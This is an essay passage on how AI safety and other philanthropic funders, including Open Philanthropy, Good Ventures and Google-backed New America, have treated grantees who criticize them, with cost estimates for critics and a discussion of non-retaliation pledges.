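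He also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but doesn't act to make anyone take it. Karnofsky believed advanced AI could work the same way and would be much safer if it did, so a group that encouraged people to build agents might increase the danger. His last major objection was that future AI would probably look so different from the institute's picture that the institute's theory would be irrelevant.

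He was just as critical of the organization. He said it had few impressive endorsements and no clear goals to measure itself by, and that its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational without good evidence. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in a year when its budget was $541,080. He concluded that donors would probably do more for the institute's own mission by withholding their money.

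In this exchange the funder, Karnofsky, was criticizing a possible grantee, and the institute's supporters criticized him in return. They dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings, and some thought he rejected their ideas only because they sounded absurd. When he changed his mind, he sided with people who had criticized him.

Karnofsky also said in advance what might persuade him. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of replies that the institute officially endorsed, and wrote that more impressive achievements or endorsements might also change his views. Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favor.

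In a comment under his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser designated three official responses, including one by Yudkowsky on tool AI. They totaled 13,940 words, a little over a quarter of the length allowed. One listed organizational improvements since September 2011, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and having several people check the bank accounts. Karnofsky thanked both men but answered that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team would need to be.

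### What had changed by 2016

Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on September 6, 2016, that he had gone from skeptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. He gave the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*.

| Subject | His earlier view | His view in 2016 | What or whom he credited | What followed |
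|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Experts probably had good reasons not to worry | The risk was real, and no established field had the relevant expertise | The reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a 2015 safety conference | AI risk became a priority for grants |
| Effective altruism | An interesting community with few accomplishments | The closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group | The researcher Carl Shulman, staff at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute | Grants to help the community grow |
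| Speculative projects | Good work needs constant feedback from results | Careful reasoning can sometimes succeed without it | The history of philanthropy and science | Less resistance to long-term bets |

On AI, he had been most puzzled that so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that they had strong counterarguments, probably about tools and agents. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and got the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the topic or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

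When *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised the book, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem," that of giving AI systems goals that match human values. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not convince him, and none of the researchers he read used his tool argument. Reports from a conference held by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in Puerto Rico persuaded him that there were no hidden counterarguments. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by rewarding successful actions, also made agents look easier to build than he had assumed.

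Karnofsky admitted plainly that his earlier views were wrong. He was easier on himself about how he had reached them, writing that he did not feel he had been stubborn or illogical and that he had changed his mind mainly because of new observations. But he also said that many people had educated themselves better than he had with similar effort, and had rationally disagreed with him. The admission had a real audience, since Cari Tuna, one half of his main donor couple, had reviewed a draft of the 2012 critique and seen the arguments he was now giving up.

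Karnofsky named people, but he gave more credit to events than to anyone's arguments. He thought *Superintelligence* made much the same case that MIRI had been making "without much success," only more clearly and carefully, and how other people received that case changed his mind more than the case itself. He also gave his critics some direct credit, writing that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom or MIRI's staff, and that MIRI had fixed some of the problems he had complained about. He linked to a conversation that had changed his view of how such people reason, apparently the one he had with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky about existential risk in January 2014. He now thought they generally argued that the probability of disaster was substantial, rather than that even a minuscule chance would justify the spending.

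A critic might find this discouraging, because MIRI had been making the argument for years and Karnofsky changed his mind only after a mainstream AI researcher endorsed it and others failed to refute it. But he had said publicly in 2012 that endorsements might persuade him, so he was following a test he had set himself.

Funding followed the change of mind. Open Philanthropy helped fund a Future of Life Institute grant program in 2015 and made AI risk a priority in 2016. On the day Karnofsky's essay appeared, MIRI (2016) announced the $500,000 grant and called it the largest it had ever received. Open Philanthropy still doubted MIRI's research, but its advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the value alignment problem early, so the grant came close to paying a critic for having been right.

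### Tolerance or a new peer group?

A skeptic could say that Karnofsky simply joined his critics. He wrote that people who share Open Philanthropy's basic premises have "a unique sort of usefulness as both collaborators and critics," and that effective altruism was the most logical place to find them. He said he also valued critics who question the whole idea of doing as much good as possible. But the lessons he drew included giving more weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant people in effective altruism, and less to a lack of support from recognized experts.

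The lesson was reasonable, because the experts he had deferred to turned out not to have studied the question. But it favors insiders. If a grantee from outside the community thought the funder had exaggerated AI risk, and most specialists in her field agreed, she would have had a better chance of persuading Karnofsky in 2012, before he drew this lesson.

Karnofsky himself brought up his social circle. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had reviewed the 2012 critique, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and then joined Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky called this a relatively minor factor. Beckstead was also the main investigator of the 2016 MIRI grant and led the new grants to the effective altruism community. By 2019, Open Philanthropy listed a "Committee for Effective Altruism Support" as the investigator of MIRI's next renewal.

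The skeptic's account works less well for the years when Karnofsky was changing his mind. He had publicly described the institute as badly run, his friends in technical fields often found his tool argument intuitive, and most people considered the topic "wacky." An intolerant funder could have dropped the subject without anyone outside a small community noticing. His record is good evidence that he could publicly concede an argument to people he had criticized harshly, but weaker evidence of how Open Philanthropy would treat critics who never become friends. A likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 therefore seems fairer than the 6 in the table. That would put the grantee's expected loss at roughly $19,000 to $26,500.

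### Mistakes pages and lessons learned

Some organizations keep public lists of their errors. An older version of GiveWell's mistakes page lists "overaggressive and inappropriate marketing" in 2007, several years of problems with tone, and poor use of research time in 2011. A critic could check whether the page included her complaint, and GiveWell asked readers to report anything missing. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, says in *Our mistakes* that it wants readers to be able to judge whether its corrections are adequate.

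A published list of mistakes is better evidence than a general statement of humility because the organization admits specific failures. But the organization chooses the entries, and a marketing blunder is much easier to admit than a bad strategy. It can also describe an error without mentioning that someone had warned about it, and then a grantee learns nothing about what happened to that person.

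GiveWell has gone further by estimating how much money its mistakes affected. In 2023, it looked for flaws in its own work on its four top charities, and found 4 mistakes and 10 areas that needed more work (Clark 2025, *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*). It thought that fixing them could add $5 million to $40 million in grants it would not otherwise have made in 2024, and remove a similar amount from grants it would have made, out of about $325 million. GiveWell later checked how its decisions had changed. This is excellent practice, but GiveWell assigned these critics to the task, so their experience is weak evidence of how it treats people who volunteer criticism.

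"Lessons learned" pages are usually weaker evidence of tolerance. Open Philanthropy's "Notable Lessons" page lists 28 items, most of which explain how the organization thinks about philanthropy. Karnofsky's essay is among them, but none of the summaries names an outside critic who was right. In late 2025 Coefficient published another set of lessons in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, addressed to philanthropists considering its approach. Such advice may be useful to other donors, but an intolerant funder could easily write it.

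A funder can also credit an outside opinion for a change in funding without naming its source. When Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI in 2017, partly because of one researcher's praise, it did not identify the researcher, who may well have wanted privacy. Other grantees could see that outside opinion had changed a grant, but they couldn't tell how independent the researcher was. The researcher was also praising a grantee, which is much easier than criticizing the funder.

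### Convenient updates since 2025

No AI safety funder appears to have published an update with all three parts in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a personal update by Dylan Matthews, a former Vox journalist who now works at Coefficient. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalled attending an effective altruism conference in 2015 and writing an article in which he worried about the movement's turn toward AI. He now thinks it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong not to take the technology seriously. He named people he had met there who had been right to, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. He also credited the writer Scott Alexander with the best answer to his article at the time.

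Matthews's mistake was much like Karnofsky's. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. The post is candid and probably sincere, but it was also convenient, because it brought Matthews into line with his employer. One reader replied that being right about AI's importance is different from having made AI safer, and that it was fair to doubt the latter. Coefficient would find it much more painful to concede that this doubt is fair, since its grants are supposed to make AI safer.

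Berger's account of his own early doubts has the same limitation, because he credits his own staff for a strategy that his organization already follows. He told Smith that events were bearing out what his colleagues had predicted many years ago, and that Coefficient's early bets on AI looked "quite prescient."

Coefficient's most embarrassing concession would be to critics who think it overrates AI risk, because it expects to spend around $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. Conceding to Yudkowsky that its past timelines were too long would also be embarrassing, but it would support spending more now. Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, a critic, but the gift would count as a publicly credited change of mind only if he also said what MIRI had been right about.

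### Paying grantees who change the funder's mind

A funder could also routinely credit the people who change its mind. In the comments on Open Philanthropy's 2018 guidance, a reader named Ben proposed that it pick the grantees who had most changed its mind on something important and give each "a small but non-symbolic amount of extra money," with a clear explanation of the reason. It would list these awards on a public page and show it to new applicants. Ben imagined the funder telling applicants that it had once supported a group for six months because only that group had pointed out a big mistake, not because it liked the group's work.

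Each award would be a credited update with all three parts, and a page of them would show grantees how often the funder changes its mind and about what. The page would matter more than the money. If a grantee has a one in five chance of persuading the funder, a $20,000 award is worth an expected $4,000 to her, and the award would have to be $225,000 to cover an expected loss of $45,000. But if the page were as convincing as the last row of the table, it would cut her expected loss by $35,000.

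An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the organization often wanted smaller feedback, and thought large rewards could take a fair amount of work to get right. Ben answered that they would eventually influence everyday conversations too. Open Philanthropy promised to keep the idea in mind but does not seem to have adopted it.

Ben had also anticipated the main danger, "goodharting," in which people aim at a measure instead of the thing it is meant to measure. A grantee who wants an award has a reason to save an objection she would otherwise have mentioned in passing, or to look for something the funder is almost ready to concede. A program officer who has already decided to end a program might hint at his doubts to a friendly grantee and then let her persuade him. The awards page would then fill up with criticism the funder had never minded, even if nobody lied.

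The funder could reduce the risk by recording its position before it hears the criticism, as Karnofsky did in 2012, and by paying only after it has changed a decision. But it would still reward only the critics who succeed. Grantees also need to know what happens to critics who make a serious accusation and convince nobody, so it would help if the funder published some of the criticism it rejected and showed whether those critics kept their grants.

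### Late updates, independent critics and reasoned refusals

Admitting a mistake is less embarrassing once everyone else has changed their mind, so a grantee should measure how long a funder took to update after good evidence became available. Karnofsky's essay came nine years after he was introduced to AI risk, and by then Elon Musk had given money to the cause and Karnofsky was wondering whether it was still neglected. But his main evidence arrived in 2014 and early 2015, and he had accepted the risk as real by early 2015, so his update looks reasonably prompt.

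Some foundations wait until they are closing to discuss their mistakes publicly. The Atlantic Philanthropies' *2020 Hindsights Top 10 Lessons* drew on discussions with current and former staff and board members about 35 years of grantmaking, including its mistakes. Historians and other funders may learn a lot from it, but a closing foundation has no future grants to withhold, so grantees can infer little from its candor about how it treated critics while it still had money to give.

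It also matters whom the funder credits. Bostrom and Russell had university posts and did not need Open Philanthropy's approval, so it could praise them and still punish more vulnerable critics. MIRI had more to gain from that approval, but in 2016 it held reserves of at least $2.4 million, more than its yearly budget of about $2 million. A grantee whose salary depends on one funder would learn more if the funder credited someone in the same position with changing its mind, especially if it did so over the objections of the program officer who handles that person's grant.

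A funder can also listen carefully and remain unconvinced. In 2016 Open Philanthropy let MIRI's staff read its critical write-up before publication, released the outside reviews of MIRI's published papers, and said what would change its mind. It would probably increase its support if a stronger case for the research emerged, and would probably stop renewing within two or three years if none did. An intolerant funder could imitate much of this, because a long technical explanation can disguise a grudge. But doing so would give the critic specific claims to rebut and a standard to hold the funder to. If tolerant funders did this 40 percent of the time and intolerant ones 20 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 2, higher than for an admission of error that names nobody. After the favorable review in 2017, Open Philanthropy kept to its standard and increased the grant sooner than it had expected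 to.

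## When the grantmaker is tolerant but the donor may not be

Open Philanthropy's staff decided how to answer MIRI's objections, but nearly all the money they recommended for MIRI came from Moskovitz and Tuna. A program officer can sincerely welcome criticism, and a grantee who believes him can still lose her grant because the donor objects to her. A manager may also never put her grant forward because he guesses that her criticism would make the donor dislike her, even if the program officer admires her and the donor has never heard of her.

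Suppose the grantee with $300,000 at stake has good evidence about her program officer and thinks there is a 95 percent chance that he is tolerant. She knows less about the donor and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that he is. If intolerant, each would retaliate half the time, but the donor can react only to criticism that reaches him. Suppose a private complaint has a 20 percent chance of reaching him and a public essay has a 60 percent chance.

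| How she criticizes | Her expected loss | Her expected loss if the program officer were certainly tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| In private | $16,300 | $9,000 |
| In public | $33,800 | $27,000 |

To bring her loss below the values in the right-hand column, she has to learn something about the donor, because more evidence about the program officer can't lower it that far.

### Good Ventures leaves several areas

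For years the donor, Good Ventures, was easy to forget because it had no full-time staff and relied on the recommendations of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell. According to Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, it turned down almost nothing that Open Philanthropy recommended.

That changed on June 14, 2024, when *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) announced on the EA Forum that the foundation was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and would not expand into new causes in the near term. These areas made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one program. Good Ventures said that working in so many fields had stretched it too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" to. It apologized to the grantees and said that the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and that Open Philanthropy's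 staff had not made the decision.

Neither announcement listed the areas. Berger gave one example, saying that Good Ventures did not plan to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Readers pieced together others in the comments, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

Berger also wrote that Open Philanthropy would have a higher bar for grants that could draw on Good Ventures' limited "bandwidth," meaning its leaders' time and energy. This is understandable, but it requires staff to predict how much trouble a grant might cause the donor before they recommend it. A grantee who publicly attacks the donor will probably cause some, so a program officer with no grudge against her could pass her over just by following the new rule.

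### Lightcone's funding

Lightcone runs LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears, and Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy had been a major funder. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* reproduces a record of a two-year, $4.5 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in September 2022. In 2023, it recommended another $2.96 million over two years. Most of it was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did.

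Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw before Good Ventures announced anything. Habryka's account of that decision is unflattering to the grantmaker. He said that after six months of delays, when he still expected to explain his other plans, staff unexpectedly told him they would fund only LessWrong. He also said they had discouraged him for years from working on SFF and Lightspeed Grants, which he hoped would bring more donors into the field. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave those projects to Jaan Tallinn.

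The 2024 exit then closed off most of what remained. Habryka wrote that Lightcone obviously worked on AI safety, but apparently not in a way that allowed Open Philanthropy to fund it. Late that year Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and asked the public for $3 million to cover the next twelve months. It survived, and in December 2025 *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025) asked for about $2 million more.

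### The exchange between Habryka and Moskovitz

Habryka and Moskovitz argued about the exit at length in the comments under Berger's post. Moskovitz later deleted his account, so the forum now shows his comments as anonymous, alongside those of other people. Many of his are still easy to identify, because he writes about "my decisions" or the replies address him by name.

Habryka's main complaint was that Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" rather than just cutting back to fewer priorities. He believed this because of an email he had received and what he had heard from others. He thought this was dangerous in AI safety, where nobody knows in advance which strange idea will turn out to matter. He wanted Open Philanthropy to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk.

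Moskovitz replied that he couldn't know all the grantees, and had disagreed with the results too often to trust them by default. He had first tried to cut more selectively, but when he made a grant, he couldn't predict well enough whether he would regret it. He also no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgment enough. So he made a broad cut, knowing it would probably sacrifice some good work. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote of the rationalists, the community around LessWrong. Elsewhere he said he was tired of discovering that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

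Moskovitz made the most important concession in a friendlier part of the thread. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy's staff had many different opinions, and that a lot of them agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him. Since Moskovitz didn't work in their office, he accepted Habryka's reading of how they felt and concluded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions." He said he had not been aiming for that and would try to mitigate it. Habryka offered to message him about other chilling effects as he noticed them.

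Moskovitz was relying on one critic's impressions, so we can't tell from his remark how many people kept quiet or about what. But he seems to have been talking mainly about the grantmaker's own employees. If they were holding back, a program officer could have sympathized with a grantee but been nervous about defending her.

The exchange itself is evidence that Moskovitz tolerates criticism. Habryka told him that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world," and Moskovitz kept talking to him. He accepted considerable responsibility for the time lost in finding other donors, and said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board. Few donors who give as much as he does would spend hours answering strangers on a forum. Suppose a tolerant donor would do this 15 percent of the time and an intolerant one 5 percent. The grantee's estimate of the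 probability that he is tolerant then rises from 0.70 to about 0.88, and the donor's part of her expected loss from a public essay falls from $27,000 to about $11,300. That loss would have fallen further if Lightcone had kept its funding.

Moskovitz also came away with reasons not to comment again. When people asked him to explain specific decisions, he answered that every additional detail gave critics more to attack, and that he would "choose to be less legible instead." He also wrote that speaking up had been a mistake, though he then apologized for getting frustrated. Other donors who read the thread may have decided to stay out of such discussions. That would be a pity, because grantees learned more about him from his comments than from the official announcement.

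### A more tolerant grantmaker than donor?

In November 2024, Habryka distinguished between the grantmaker and the donor in a reply to Luke Muehlhauser, who had written that Open Philanthropy was comfortable with disagreement. Habryka agreed that it would work with people who were highly critical of it. But his "honest best guess" was that this was much less true of Good Ventures, and that publicly criticizing Moskovitz could well affect whether a grant went through.

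Habryka knew both organizations well, but he had also lost funding from them, and he offered no example of a grant that failed for this reason. Muehlhauser disputed parts of his broader account. Habryka thought Good Ventures still supplied over 95 percent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was false, including for his own AI policy team. He said his colleagues had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year, some of it to organizations that Good Ventures had just stopped funding. He also described Good Ventures as among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his team advised. If he is right, a grantee who fears Good Ventures may find other funders pickier.

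Habryka gave his fullest account in a podcast the following spring. *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton, 2025) summarizes his main claim, which is that Moskovitz became more worried about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. On Habryka's account, a project had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff didn't talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions.

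If this is accurate, even a donor with mild preferences could have a large effect. Suppose he would object to 5 percent of proposals, and staff can guess only roughly which ones. They might avoid 20 percent to be safe, and he would never find out about the 15 percent he would have accepted. Staff would have trouble seeing an outspoken grantee as obviously safe, even if the donor would have liked her.

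The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided, which Habryka also regretted. The hosts had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode. It declined but sent a written response, which they linked to and read out at the end. It deserves credit for replying, but listeners couldn't hear its staff answer follow-up questions, whereas Moskovitz had answered them on the forum. In the discussion afterward, a reader objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the focus on reputation too narrow. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had been frustrated by particular misreadings but had confirmed the general picture.

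On October 1, 2025, an update to Berger's original post announced that Good Ventures had partly reversed itself and was again open to funding work on digital minds. For the time being, it would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, which it had partly avoided, and a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-run strategy. The update played down the change on the grounds that Open Philanthropy was by then working more with other donors, and it did not mention Lightcone or the rationalists.

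### Retaliation, reputation or endorsement

Three explanations of the exit make different predictions about who should have lost money.

| Explanation | Who should lose funding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Critics, while quieter groups doing similar work keep their grants | Lightcone's head was a harsh critic | The cuts also hit shrimp and wild animal welfare, and Habryka himself described a cut to a whole community |
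| Reputation | Groups that could embarrass the donor, whatever they think of him | Moskovitz at first agreed that this was a large part of it | He kept funding AI safety, which attracted plenty of bad press |
| Endorsement | Groups whose work the donor doesn't want to answer for | His most consistent explanation, and he hoped others would fund the work | He said he thought the areas were valuable in expectation |

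Retaliation explains the least, because it is hard to see how shrimp welfare researchers could have offended anyone. Rethink Priorities, whose research includes animal welfare, lost support for its projects on invertebrates and wild animals, and another foundation took over funding its insect work through 2026. The broader cut could still have included retaliation against Lightcone, but showing that would require finding a similar rationalist organization that had a more diplomatic leader and kept its grant. Moskovitz also later gave $10 million to MIRI, which belongs to the same community and had been rude about Open Philanthropy. That makes a simple grudge less likely, although MIRI had criticized his grantmaker, while Habryka's criticism was partly of Moskovitz himself.

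Concern for reputation clearly had some influence. When Habryka guessed that reputation and "weirdness" were key considerations, Moskovitz called this basically right and added that the harm fell on the whole movement. He said digital minds research encouraged people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on us. He later withdrew the comment because readers thought it was only about public relations. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as scarcer than money. Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press had concerned areas Good Ventures would keep funding. Moskovitz agreed that this press would continue but still preferred to attract less of it.

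Endorsement seems to explain the most, provided it includes willingness to take responsibility. Moskovitz could think insect welfare was a good bet and still not want to defend it when he would rather be helping chickens or pigs. He said he had proposed giving a large sum to an independent organization that would choose the grants, but his team persuaded him that critics would blame him anyway. People in San Francisco already associated him with a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because of a grant to a group that later supported the politician. Still, by 2026 he was giving through SFF and Lightcone Commons, which leave the recommendations to others. He may have become more comfortable with other people's choices, or he may have been happier to share the responsibility with other donors.

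A donor who funds only what he endorses isn't retaliating, and most people would say he is entitled to choose grants that way. But a grantee may be as reluctant to criticize him as she would be to criticize a vindictive donor. If he worries about his reputation, a public attack on him is bad publicity, and funding the attacker may bring more. If he needs to believe in the work he funds, he learns from her criticism that she doesn't share his outlook. In either case he could stop funding her without resentment, and to outsiders this would look the same as revenge.

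Good Ventures made this harder to judge by not publishing the list. Grantees who don't know the limits have to avoid any topic that might be excluded. If the list had been public, researchers working on the listed topics would have known to look for funding elsewhere, and everyone else could have worried less. Moskovitz had a real reason to withhold details, since people would have argued over every item. But he avoided those arguments partly by leaving grantees to worry about topics he may not have objected to.

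Habryka and Moskovitz agreed that the field needed more donors but disagreed about whether new donors should work with Open Philanthropy. Habryka thought its staff would keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation when they advised someone else, so a large new donor should hire people away and start a separate organization. Moskovitz hoped other donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him, because he thought his power came from the lack of alternatives rather than his board seat. Berger said Open Philanthropy was already open to supporting the abandoned areas with other people's money, though one anonymous commenter had heard otherwise from former grantees.

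### Google and New America

A dispute at a Washington think tank shows how a donor's displeasure can reach a critic through a manager. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, according to Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017). Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, had chaired New America until 2016 and also gave it his own money. New America's Open Markets program, led by Barry Lynn, studied monopolies and had become increasingly critical of large technology companies.

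In June 2017 Lynn posted a statement praising the European Union's $2.7 billion fine against Google. PYMNTS, citing the New York Times, reported that Schmidt complained to New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, and that the statement disappeared from the website and returned hours later. Days later, Slaughter told Lynn that New America and Open Markets should part ways. His team left with him.

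The Intercept (2017) obtained emails in which Lynn insisted to his superiors that pressure from Google had ended his program. Sarah Miller, a member of his team, told Axios that Slaughter had talked to Lynn about a message from Schmidt. Fortune (2017) reported that Slaughter assured Lynn by email that his views and writing had played no part in her decision. She also publicly called the suggestion that Google had lobbied for it "absolutely false," and added in New America (2017) that Open Markets' position was not news to Google after more than ten years. Henry Farrell noted in *A liberal think tank has just pushed out an employee* that Schmidt also denied that his displeasure had anything to do with the decision. New America said the reason was that Lynn had not been open and collegial with his colleagues.

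An earlier email from Slaughter is more informative than these denials and accusations, which came after the break, when everyone had a reason to give a favorable account. In June 2016, around the time of an Open Markets conference with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker, Slaughter told Lynn that New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google. Common Dreams (2017) quotes her asking him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others." New America itself published the email and pointed out that it had continued to support Open Markets for another year. This counts in its favor, since a manager who simply did what Google wanted would probably have acted sooner.

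Schmidt may never have asked for anyone's dismissal. The 2016 email shows that Slaughter was thinking about what Google would tolerate, and that she presented Lynn's work as a risk to his colleagues' salaries. Lynn could reasonably have felt pressure from that even if she later dismissed him for being difficult to work with. Slaughter worked for the grantee, not for a grantmaker, so his case shows that a manager's tolerance matters too. A researcher at an AI safety lab may have a tolerant donor and program officer and still find that her director wants her to stay quiet until the grant is renewed.

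Lynn was criticizing Google, the company that the money came from, rather than its philanthropy. AI safety researchers may soon be in the same position with many of their donors.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

The field is becoming less dependent on Good Ventures. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) said that the foundation was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted, and described a major shift toward working with other donors. Much of the new money comes from the AI industry. TNW reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold roughly $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10 percent a year, that would be about $37 billion. If only 2 percent of that went to AI safety, it would be about $740 million, not far below what Coefficient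 expects to spend on the field in 2026.

This mostly helps a grantee who wants to criticize Coefficient, because she can seek funding elsewhere if Coefficient drops her. But the new donors may have ties to Coefficient. Berger said that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation compare notes, and the foundation has hired one of his senior colleagues.

Having several new donors may not help a grantee who wants to criticize Anthropic or OpenAI, because the donors can be independent of one another and still own shares in the same company. If she argues that Anthropic is reckless and should stop training larger models, she threatens the wealth of many of them at once. They may also have friends at the company, or have spent years building what she wants to stop. Open Philanthropy didn't face this problem when it extended a general welcome to its critics in 2018, because criticism of its grants was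 unlikely to affect Facebook's stock price.

Suppose a donor has $1 billion in shares of an AI company, and a grantee's report has a 1 percent chance of lowering their value by 5 percent. Funding the report costs him an expected $500,000 on top of the grant. This loss doesn't depend on how tolerant he is, so it could discourage even a donor who holds no grudges. Donors who worry about AI may gladly accept the loss, and many presumably work at these companies because they take the risks seriously. But a grantee can't assume that someone who enjoys arguing about AI timelines will also pay for an attack on his employer.

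*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the organizations that test AI systems. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for environmental inspectors through a charity called "Carboniferous Giving." He shows why outsiders might distrust the evaluators, but not that any evaluator has softened a finding to please a donor. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI suggests that philanthropy can pay for uncomfortable work, but OpenAI had invited Redwood in, and Redwood's money came from Coefficient, not OpenAI shareholders.

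Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. The donor would then no longer profit personally, which should reduce the temptation to protect the company. Some temptation would remain, because a charity that holds AI shares has less to give away when the shares fall. Coefficient's plan to give its own AI gains to a malaria charity goes further, since its AI safety budget wouldn't grow with those shares. However, the plan doesn't bind other donors.

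A donor who welcomes criticism of his own company could say so by name. A grantee invited to criticize "our strategy" has no reason to think that she may also criticize Anthropic. Naming the company would still be cheap talk, but it would be more awkward to go back on, and she would know what he had invited her to criticize. Other grantees would have better evidence if he then renewed the grant of someone who had called for tighter regulation of that company, because he would have paid for criticism that could cost him far more than the grant.

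## Promises not to retaliate and ways to enforce them

A donor who tells grantees that they may criticize his company could also promise in writing that they won't lose their grants for doing so. Such a promise is a commitment, rather than just a firmer invitation, only if grantees can find out when he breaks it and he then loses something.

### What a usable pledge must cover

A pledge not to retaliate should name everyone who can affect the grant. If it covers only the grantmaker's staff, the donor can still reject a grant they recommend. Even if it also covers the donor, an outside adviser can still persuade the program officer not to renew a grant because the grantee was rude about the adviser's friends.

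The pledge should also list the kinds of criticism it protects. Almost any funder would protect a complaint about late payments. The grantee needs to know whether she is just as safe criticizing the funder's strategy, a staff member's conduct or the donor's business, and whether she can do so in a public essay as well as a private email. A funder could reasonably exclude deliberate lies and leaks of confidential information.

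Retaliation can also take forms other than refusing a grant. A pledge that covered only refusals would still let a program officer with a grudge reduce the sum, take four months over a renewal that normally takes one, or give a lukewarm reference when another grantmaker calls.

Finally, a promise not to retaliate needs someone to judge complaints and a consequence when the judge finds a breach. The judge should not be the accused person or their boss, and needs access to the internal notes on the grant. Disciplining the program officer might deter others from retaliating, but it doesn't restore the critic's funding, so the funder should also have to reopen the decision.

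The hardest part of the pledge to write is the exception that lets a funder judge the merit of a critic's work. Suppose a grantee publishes an attack on her funder that badly misreads its grants data. Her program officer may fairly conclude that her research is careless too. Making him ignore the essay would exclude real evidence about her work, but if he may consider it, anyone with a grudge can call an essay careless. A workable compromise might be to let him count an error only if he would have counted the same error in an essay that praised the funder, and to make him write down the error.

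### What funders have promised

No AI safety grantmaker appears to have published a promise not to retaliate against critics. Coefficient Giving tells grantees in its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* that it greatly values all feedback, "especially negative feedback." It directs concerns about ethical or professional standards to EthicsPoint, an outside reporting service, and says that staff who weren't involved in the matter will see the report. A grantee who suspected retaliation could probably report it there. But Coefficient doesn't promise that criticizing it won't hurt anyone's chances of funding, or say what it would do if it found that retaliation had occurred.

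Some older foundations promise not to retaliate against grantees, but these promises mainly cover reports of wrongdoing. Under the Packard Foundation's *Whistleblower Policy* (2024), a grantee who reports a suspected breach of law, ethics or accounting rules in good faith faces "no risk of retribution," and staff who retaliate face serious discipline. The foundation's president or general counsel normally starts the investigation. The policy doesn't protect a grantee who simply criticizes Packard's strategy, since that isn't reporting a breach.

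Cal Wellness' *Non-Retaliation Policy / Whistleblower Policy* is stronger in two respects. The California health funder has its outside lawyer handle complaints, although that lawyer still works for the foundation. It also says that victims of retaliation are entitled to "appropriate corrective action," which could presumably include reconsidering a grant. The policy covers concerns about the foundation's "operating policies." That phrase appears in a list with accounting systems and audits, which suggests that it doesn't cover grantmaking strategy, though a determined critic might argue that it does.

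The MacArthur Foundation's *Reporting Illegal or Unethical Conduct* lets grantees report concerns, but its clause against retaliation mentions only employees. The foundation's *Our Commitment to Fairness and Courtesy* names a senior officer to whom applicants can complain about process, but states that he can't hear appeals of grant decisions. The Rank Foundation likewise excludes grant refusals from its complaints policy. Foundations have a good reason for these exclusions, since most rejected applicants would otherwise have a reason to appeal. But the exclusions also prevent a critic from using these procedures to complain about losing her grant.

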